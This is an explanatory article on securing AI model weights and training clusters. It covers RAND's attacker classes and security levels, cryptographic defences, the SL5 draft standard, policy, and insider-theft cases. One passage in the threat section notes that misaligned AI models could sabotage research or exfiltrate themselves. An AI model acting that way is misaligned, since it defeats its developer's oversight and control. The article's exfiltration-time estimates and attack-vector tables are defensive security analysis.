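# Information security and cryptography for protecting AI training infrastructure

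## What a training cluster holds, who attacks it, and the basic tools of defence

Information security for AI training infrastructure is the practice of protecting AI models, and the computers that produce them, against theft and sabotage. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The training cluster (the chips, networks, storage and management systems used to train a model) also needs protection, because an intruder there can sabotage the model as well as steal it. Many of the tools for this come from cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving where it came from. Proposals for governing AI development use the same tools, for instance in chips that would check whether their owner is following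 an agreed rule.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes a mainly financial case for starting with the weights. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief with the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its layers, which the structure of the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. These prices are dated, but copying a model still costs much less than making one.

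### One training run, zone by zone

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects the site to the outside world. The data storage zone holds datasets and models. The computing zone contains the accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that specialise in AI arithmetic. The management zone contains the administrators' tools. The draft does not cover buildings, power or cooling.

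A training run begins when transfer nodes in the access zone pull in text, video and other raw data and pass it to storage. Machines in the computing zone then convert the data into tokens. No weights exist yet, but poisoned data introduced at this stage can damage the model later. The transfer nodes also carry outgoing traffic, which makes them an obvious route for exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can limit the transfer rate in both directions, and a cap on outgoing data is called an egress limit.

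Next, a scheduler in the management zone assigns the job to accelerators. The same zone handles identities, permissions and logs. It also controls servers below the level of the operating system, through each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine, replace its firmware (the built-in low-level software) and control how it starts up. An intruder who controls this zone can get at the weights even if they never pass through it, by changing what runs on the machines that hold them.

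Fast links join the accelerators within and across racks, because a large model does not fit on one chip. At each training step, the accelerators run a batch of data through the model, measure the error, and compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction for each weight. They then exchange gradients over the network and update the weights, repeating this many thousands of times. Throughout, the weights are unencrypted in the memory beside each accelerator and in its computing cores, because the chip has to do arithmetic on the actual numbers, so encrypting the disks does not protect them there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around this memory and these cores. An easier attack is possible on shared hardware, where the next customer may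 be able to read what is left in an accelerator's memory if the system fails to clear it after a job.

Hardware on this scale fails often. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, and GPU failures alone caused more than half of them, according to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). So the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. The paper's system keeps frequent compressed updates in a machine's own memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack, and sends complete copies to remote storage. This design is good for recovery, but each tier also gives a thief another place to look for the weights.

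The file format also makes the weights easier to steal. Each accelerator saves its own fragment of the optimiser's data (running averages used to update the weights), but the weights typically go into a single file so that the model is ready to use at any time (*LLMTailor*, 2026). An operator can encrypt that file in storage, but the protection ends whenever a machine loads the file.

Finally, the weights go to the serving machines, which run the model and answer requests. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by having its own attempts at tasks scored, this happens throughout the run, because separate accelerators generate the attempts and need fresh weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends updated weights straight from the training GPUs to every serving GPU, with a full set of weights in each replica of the model. In *RLBoost* (2025),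 every training machine instead copies the full weights into a buffer in its ordinary memory, and serving machines fetch them from there. That buffer, too, is plaintext unless the processor encrypts its memory. Such a cluster therefore holds many complete copies of the weights in working memory at once.

Outside requests reach the serving machines through a gateway in the access zone. Without accessing the weights, an attacker can collect the model's answers through this gateway and train another model on them, which is called distillation. If a developer lets customers run the model on their own premises, the weights are stored in buildings the developer doesn't control.

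### How big the file is

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. This is a realistic size: the French company Mistral released one in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

- 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB)
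- 2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits
- 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A thief with full use of an ordinary 10 Gbit/s data-centre link could copy out the 2 TB model in less than half an hour. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, as many serving systems do, halves the time. Han and colleagues calculate that a full training snapshot takes 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working weights and twelve for a high-precision master copy and the optimiser's data. That comes to 14 TB, which would take a little over three hours to copy. The thief needs the full snapshot only to resume training exactly where the developer left off, since the 2 TB of working weights is enough to run the model.

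Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, its weights would occupy 5.6 TB and take about 75 minutes to copy over a 10 Gbit/s link.

Inside the cluster, the system in *fabric-lib* (2025) updates a trillion-parameter model across machines in 1.3 seconds, from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs. The internal network has to be that fast or the accelerators sit idle. The outgoing link can be much slower, and egress limits rely on this difference. Reducing that link from 10 Gbit/s to 10 Mbit/s lengthens the time needed to copy the model out from 27 minutes to eighteen and a half days, during which somebody may notice. RAND therefore treated the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender.

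Size protects only the weights, however. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the techniques behind a model are compact enough for someone to pass them on in a short conversation.

### What can go wrong

Security engineers group their goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people and programs can read the data. It fails when an administrator copies a checkpoint to a private drive.

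Integrity means that data and programs change only in authorised ways. An intruder who adds altered examples to the training set, so that the model later misbehaves on a chosen phrase, violates integrity even without removing any data. Faulty chips can do similar damage without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson list silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result, among the threats to a data centre.

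Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. An attacker who disables the cooling stops the training run, and one who also wipes the checkpoints may destroy months of work. Keeping more copies of each checkpoint protects against this loss, but it weakens confidentiality because each copy is another one that an attacker could steal.

### Who attacks

Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Competitors want the model or the methods behind it, and they have options other than breaking in, such as hiring an engineer who knows the methods. Insiders (employees, contractors, administrators) may have any motive, and they start with access that outsiders have to gain. States may want to steal a model or sabotage a rival's programme to slow it down, and they can use legal powers, spies and tampered hardware as well as ordinary hacking.

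AI systems are the newest kind of insider. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because developers now give them credentials and let them work inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues also include models that are misaligned (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) or under an attacker's control, which might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves. Even without malice, an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to an employee who has no clearance for it, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise.

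RAND ranks attackers by resources instead of motive. It defines five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), each with a matching security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker class | What one operation has | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable professional with existing tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
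| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

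In the right-hand column, SL1 to SL4 describe systems that would "likely" withstand attack, while SL5 describes one for which somebody could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5. Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences differ. Attackers' capabilities vary continuously, so a real attacker may fall between two classes.

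A larger restriction is that RAND built the scale for theft of weights, not for attacks on integrity or availability. A developer that reaches SL3 on this scale has a defence against thieves of a certain strength but no rating against saboteurs. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers confidentiality, integrity and availability at the top level.

### The tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. AES, the most common method, uses keys of up to 256 bits (32 bytes) and is fast enough to encrypt terabytes, so it suits checkpoints on disk and traffic between sites. Once a 2 TB file is encrypted, the defender has to guard a 32-byte key instead of the whole file. This is a large gain if the key is guarded better than the file was.

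Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This lets two machines establish a shared secret even when others can read their traffic. The method is slow, so systems normally use it to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt most of the data with that key. The sender also has to be sure whose public key it is, because an impostor who intercepts the connection can substitute their own.

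A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of SHA-256. The same input always yields the same fingerprint, while changing one bit of a 2 TB checkpoint yields a completely different one. It should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A hash reveals tampering only if the defender keeps the original fingerprint where the attacker cannot change it.

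A valid digital signature shows that a message was signed with a particular private key and has not changed since. The signer computes the signature from the message's hash with the private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Clusters use signatures to accept only approved software. However, approved software can still be flawed or malicious, and an attacker who steals a signing key can sign malware so that it passes the check.

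Encryption and signing depend on keys, and an intruder who can read a server's memory can copy any key stored there. A hardware security module is a hardened device that stores keys and does the encrypting and signing itself. Servers send it requests and receive the results, but never receive the key. An intruder on the server can misuse the module while the access lasts but cannot copy the key. RAND recommended developing similar devices with an interface for machine learning, so that models could serve customers under the strictest protection.

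Firmware can check the operating system, and the operating system can check an application, but the chain has to start with something that nothing else checks. This is the root of trust, usually a key and a little code that the manufacturer fixes in a chip so that later software cannot alter them. A flaw in the root of trust undermines every check that depends on it, and an update may be unable to repair it because the key and code are fixed.

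When a machine starts with secure boot, the root of trust's fixed code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Anything with a bad signature does not run. Secure boot is meant to stop malware in firmware, which Guo and Tomlinson warn can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. It does not protect a properly signed program from attack once that program is running.

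A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect data while it is in use, which disk and network encryption do not do. The hardware isolates an area so that even the machine's own operating system and operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. This is called confidential computing. It matters most to developers who rent machines and want to keep their model weights from the machines' owner. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the strategic next step for weight security, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs still exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

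Before sending weights to a remote TEE, their owner wants to check that the TEE is genuine. Attestation provides this check through a statement signed by the hardware. The owner sends a fresh random number. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, adds the random number, and signs the result with a key that only this chip has. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with the expected values, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement. Someone who extracts the chip's signing key can still forge new statements.

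Attestation requires the verifier to trust a chip and its maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on mathematics instead. Suppose a developer has published the hash *h* of its secret weights *w*. It can then prove the statement "I know weights *w* with hash *h*, and the model with these weights gives output *y* for input *x*". An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the statement's truth (zero knowledge). Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

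### When the owner is the attacker

A mechanism for governing AI usually consists of a rule and something that enforces it. For example, a treaty might require a licence to train a model above a certain amount of computation, and a program on each cluster could count operations and stop unlicensed runs at the limit. But the cluster's owner has a reason to cheat and has administrator rights, so the owner can edit the counter, feed it false figures or reload an expired licence.

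Building the counter into the chip, as a hardware-enabled mechanism, blocks the easy attacks, but the chip's owner can still study it in a laboratory for years. If the owner is a state, the defender faces an OC5 attacker with an insider's access. That is a worse position than any in RAND's table, since a developer guarding its own weights at least controls physical access.

Governance mechanisms therefore need the same tools that protect the weights. Secure boot can keep the owner from replacing the code that enforces the rule. Signatures let the chip tell a genuine licence or rule change from a forged one, and attestation lets a remote inspector confirm that the right code is running. A tamper-resistant enclosure makes physical attacks slower and easier to detect. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer show that a run followed the rule without giving the inspector a copy of the weights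 that thieves could steal.

Outsiders also have reasons to attack the mechanism. Whoever steals the key that signs licences can issue licences to anyone. If the design lets a regulator switch chips off remotely, anyone who steals the regulator's key can shut down clusters whose owners have broken no rules.

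## Expert threat models and security standards

RAND based the five security levels in its 2024 report on interviews with 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Nobody tested the defences by attacking a data centre. The levels are organised expert opinion, as are most of the standards that others have since built on them. How far to trust them depends on how RAND collected the opinions and where the experts disagreed.

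### From interviews to scores

RAND began by listing attack vectors, or ways to steal model weights. It included a vector if the researchers found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public. The list has 38 vectors in nine categories. Only five are specific to AI. Seven need physical access to equipment or buildings, up to a military takeover of the site, and five work through people, for example by bribing an employee or getting a spy hired.

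Many of these attacks would threaten any company with something worth stealing, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The intruders who broke into LastPass, a password-storage company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Where a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the victim had that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them takes further attacks. These are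 eleven of the 38 rows in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using one zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
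| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware (side channels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

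Each score describes a single attempt, so even a low score can mean a high chance of success over repeated attempts. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, the middle of the range for a score of 2, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. According to RAND, the leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

Nine attack vectors in the full table score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 but higher for at least one class of state attacker (RAND's text counts eight). They include side channels, spies who apply for jobs, and armed break-ins. A company concerned only about criminals can ignore these vectors, but one concerned about states has to address all of them, which is a large part of why the upper levels cost so much more.

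RAND's scores are less exact than they look. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them draft scores, collected corrections and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. It is also unclear which attacker's chances the scores measure. A note to the table refers to an arbitrary attacker within a class, while the explanation refers to the most capable one. The difference could be large in OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

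The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3. They disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains, spying and what states can do, and most of all about side channels and stocks of zero-days. SL4 and SL5 depend on these disputed estimates. RAND expects any bias in them to be towards underestimating the threat. Many of its national security interviewees had seen well-resourced state attacks and said the vast majority never became public.

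### What each level adds

RAND initially assigned each measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector that the measure counters. It then adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 is what a competent small company already does: multi-factor login, software updates, limited permissions and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops, a dedicated system manages the encryption keys, and the company logs every sensitive interaction and tracks copies of the weights. Outside specialists review its security. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

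At SL3, the company reduces the number of people who can access the weights, and those who remain work through a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also hires an elite red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses), gives them the design and the code, and has them act as a malicious employee. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights.

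SL4 raises the number of layers to four, and the company stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage, and confidential computing protects the weights in use. The security team needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. SL5 requires eight layers. The weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Everyone who enters is supervised, and software and hardware come only from the company or an extremely reliable supplier.

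Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a developer must reduce access to the low tens of people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Experts also had what RAND calls a heated debate about limiting output rates. One side thought limits would be very effective with little downside, and the other thought they would be ineffective and would badly hurt legitimate use. Settling this dispute would require measurement rather than more interviews.

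### A design for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its goal, as stated in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is for American AI developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The project produced version 0.1 of the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and it concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

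The design assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, which is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It also assumes a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a developer gets a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access to it. The design needs the assumption about the developer because it starts with an air-gapped network, which cannot serve customers over the internet. If the developer also put the same weights on public-facing servers, the design would not protect that copy.

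The air-gapped network contains smaller isolated zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold every machine with direct access to the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen there. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot run commands interactively on the live weights. The rest of the air-gapped network is less strict, and AI models can write and run their own research experiments there on confined machines with few privileges.

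Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. People carry out any data too large for the limit on encrypted drives. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that it stays encrypted if one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor.

Incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area while automated tools check it for poisoned training examples and inputs meant to manipulate a model. People then review at least a sample of what the tools flag.

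For the buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the American intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. The buildings have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. They use shielding to block radio emissions and special equipment to condition the power supply, because both can reveal what a computer is doing. Interlocking doors at every entrance stop anyone from following an authorised person inside.

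Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with vetting that ranges from baseline checks to interviews with the employee and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must belong to the highest level. The developer can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

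Today's chips do not meet the draft standard. It calls for an accelerator that protects the weights even when an attacker controls the server around it, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips the memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. Current systems also cannot prevent composition attacks, in which an intruder chains together individually authorised operations to leak data. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so developers have to negotiate for these features well before they need them.

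Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, or whether it needs the government's help. They do not know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker, and they write that the best current methods are insufficient. They are also unsure whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with two encryptors. If the links cannot, training one model across several cities may become impractical. The draft leaves defences specific to misaligned AI models for a later version.

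These gaps affect central parts of the design, because a spy who passes the vetting can become one of the two people in the room, and poisoned data that passes the screening crosses the air gap.

### What isolating the weights leaves out

The companies building AI data centres are making them less isolated in several ways. Guo and Tomlinson compared these sites with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. AI data centres have more accelerators and more users, with greater variety in both, and they run more software, which changes faster. They also exchange more data with outside systems, and customers may share a machine or even a single accelerator.

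Attackers can exploit each of these differences. In December 2022, someone planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Sharing infrastructure creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way trust dilemma: customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to keep their weights from being stolen or altered, and the operator has to worry about what both are running. Developers also link distant data centres with fast fibre to train one model using power from several sites. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each Weight Enclave in one building and tightly restricting the data that leaves it, so a developer that needs multi-site training cannot simply add SL5 later.

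The NIST draft lists fourteen threats and challenges and makes six general recommendations:

- Guard the access zone and record the queries and responses that pass through it, partly to catch distillation.
- Monitor and log activity across the whole site.
- Check every user, device and program continuously, and combine this with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing.
- Require human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production.
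- Make training jobs able to survive hardware and software failures.
- Build security and its verification into the data centre from the beginning.

The NIST draft's six recommendations are sensible and mostly familiar. They cover reliability and sabotage better than RAND's security levels do, but they are not matched to classes of attacker, so an operator that follows all six still cannot tell which kinds of thief it can stop. Compliance is voluntary for companies. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

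Isolating the weights also does little to protect the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to these "algorithmic insights" in July 2026. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A stolen technique can improve every later model the thief trains, but the thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use it fully.

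For a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. The final list has 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation, and attacks involving former employees. Some vectors are feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's carelessness with passwords or settings.

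The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) build on the corresponding levels for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and staff must accept strict travel policies and report certain relationships. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected ideas, and the benchmark includes on-site living quarters.

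Few AI researchers seem likely to accept the last of these. Besides being uncomfortable, it could hinder their work, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Their experts also disagreed, partly along professional lines. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may have seen attacks that the others have not, but outsiders cannot check this.

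### Which work should come first

Since nobody can do all of this at once, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to put the possible projects in order. They invited 30 people to preliminary interviews and five accepted. A workshop of 14 experts from industry, government and civil society then rated the importance of each project, seven more experts estimated the effort, and the researchers searched for existing work on each one. They scored 68 projects in all, using this formula:

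cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second, followed by rules for what AI agents may access, confidential computing, and research on using AI to write more secure code. A tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. A public collection of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. It scored only 8.75 for importance, the lowest of the twenty projects with published scores, but it is easy and few others are doing it. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance but had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the twenty, at 0.02.

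The exact order of importance is not very reliable. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. At most 14 people voted, so one person changing a 4 to a 5 adds 90 points and raises a project's average by at least 6.4. Only 5.9 points separate first place from fifth, so a single changed vote could have put secure code generation first. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

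The authors also disclose commercial interests. Three of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and auditing to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and its researchers helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Two of the three highest cost-effectiveness scores went to security assessments and red-teaming specifications, which are close to Irregular's business. Workshop participants and outside scorers supplied the ratings, and independent reviewers read the disclosure before judging the paper. The overlap therefore does not show that the ranking is biased, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the exercise.

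### What the law requires

None of these documents binds a private AI developer, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so the regulator may never learn of a theft that causes neither.

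New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. It also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that covers cybersecurity, and it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Developers again choose how strong their protection will be. These laws can expose a developer that breaks its own promises, but they do not require anyone to reach SL3, let alone SL5.

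### How far the evidence goes

No public trial has shown that a site built to SL4 or SL5 can withstand an attack by a state, and it is difficult to see how anyone would run one. A good red team can imitate a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, so tests at SL3 are fairly realistic. An OC5 attacker, by definition, has methods that are years ahead of public knowledge. A commercial red team lacks those methods, and a government team that has them is unlikely to publish its results. Waiting for a breach also tells us little, because victims of the best operations don't know that anything was stolen.

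Many of the same people worked on these documents, so when a later one repeats an earlier one's threat model, it should not count as independent confirmation. Sella Nevo co-wrote both RAND reports and the priorities study. Thiergart and colleagues thank Vijay Bolina, Phil Venables and Jason Clinton, all senior security specialists with experience at AI or cloud companies, and RAND thanked the same three in 2024. Bolina also co-wrote the priorities study. This overlap is natural in a small field, and these are people one would want to ask.

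The benchmarks are more useful for identifying weak security than for certifying strong security. Experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, and the vast majority of the attack vectors are based on real attacks, so a developer that keeps stray copies of its weights on laptops has a problem even if one doubts the scores. A developer that meets every SL5 benchmark has followed the best advice available, but it is unknown whether a state could still break in.

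### Whether to aim for SL5

The interviewees who thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation had a reasonable case. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Removing the internet connection helps, but people and programs still need access to a model to use it. RAND estimates that an OC5 attacker has a 60–80% chance of getting into an air-gapped network at a company with otherwise basic security, and a greater than 80% chance of getting its own candidate hired there.

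However, a defence can be worth having even if somebody can beat it. OC5 describes only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. If stealing a model takes an OC5 operation, the attacker has to give up another top target. This argument is good for most models but weaker for the most valuable ones, because a model that can automate AI research may well be a state's top target. States have also already paid for much of their equipment and many of their techniques, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

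Stronger security also slows research. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels, and its experts disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worth it. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher who wants to try a quick idea on the live weights must first get the code tested and signed. A company that accepts such delays while its competitors do not may lose its lead, and its well-protected model would then no longer be the one that matters most. Better interfaces can recover some of the lost speed by letting many people use a model without letting them copy it.

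Thiergart and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that a developer can build shielded rooms, order suitable chips and start vetting staff now, while continuing to work at its normal pace, and switch to the full regime only when a model justifies it. This seems right for anything a developer cannot add at short notice. Preparing now is also much easier to justify than running at SL5 today.

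The draft's weak point is its timing. The draft's target is to have SL5 ready by 2028 or 2029, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force itself thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has been automated. If SL5 is ready a year late, it will protect only the models that come afterwards. It cannot recover weights already copied, and it may not remove a spy who joined the company before vetting began.

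## Incidents and disclosed safeguards at AI developers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. That still appears to be true in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both had security breaches in the autumn, but neither company reports losing any weights. Around the same time, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to five leading developers asking for data on every known attempt by an adversary to obtain their weights. 中财网's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a brief Chinese news item about the letter, describes the theft of complete weights as still fairly rare, which could mean that it has happened, but names no case.

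The finding also depends on what counts as theft. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of an early Mistral customer leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. In both cases people outside the developer already had the file, so nobody had to break in. RAND's list of attack vectors includes this weakness, which it describes as finding a less secure copy.

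### Insiders

A federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that Ding moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. The indictment describes more than 500 files, most of them uploaded over about a year from May 2022, covering Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Ding allegedly pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

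Google was slow to discover this. In December 2023 it questioned Ding about recent uploads and accepted a signed assurance that Ding had deleted the files. Later that month it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google searched its older records only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Prosecutors later widened the charges, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

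The charges did not concern model weights, and an egress limit set to protect weights would hardly have slowed Ding down. At 10 Mbit/s, a two-terabyte model takes eighteen and a half days to copy. If the 500 files averaged one megabyte each, copying them all at that rate would take less than seven minutes.

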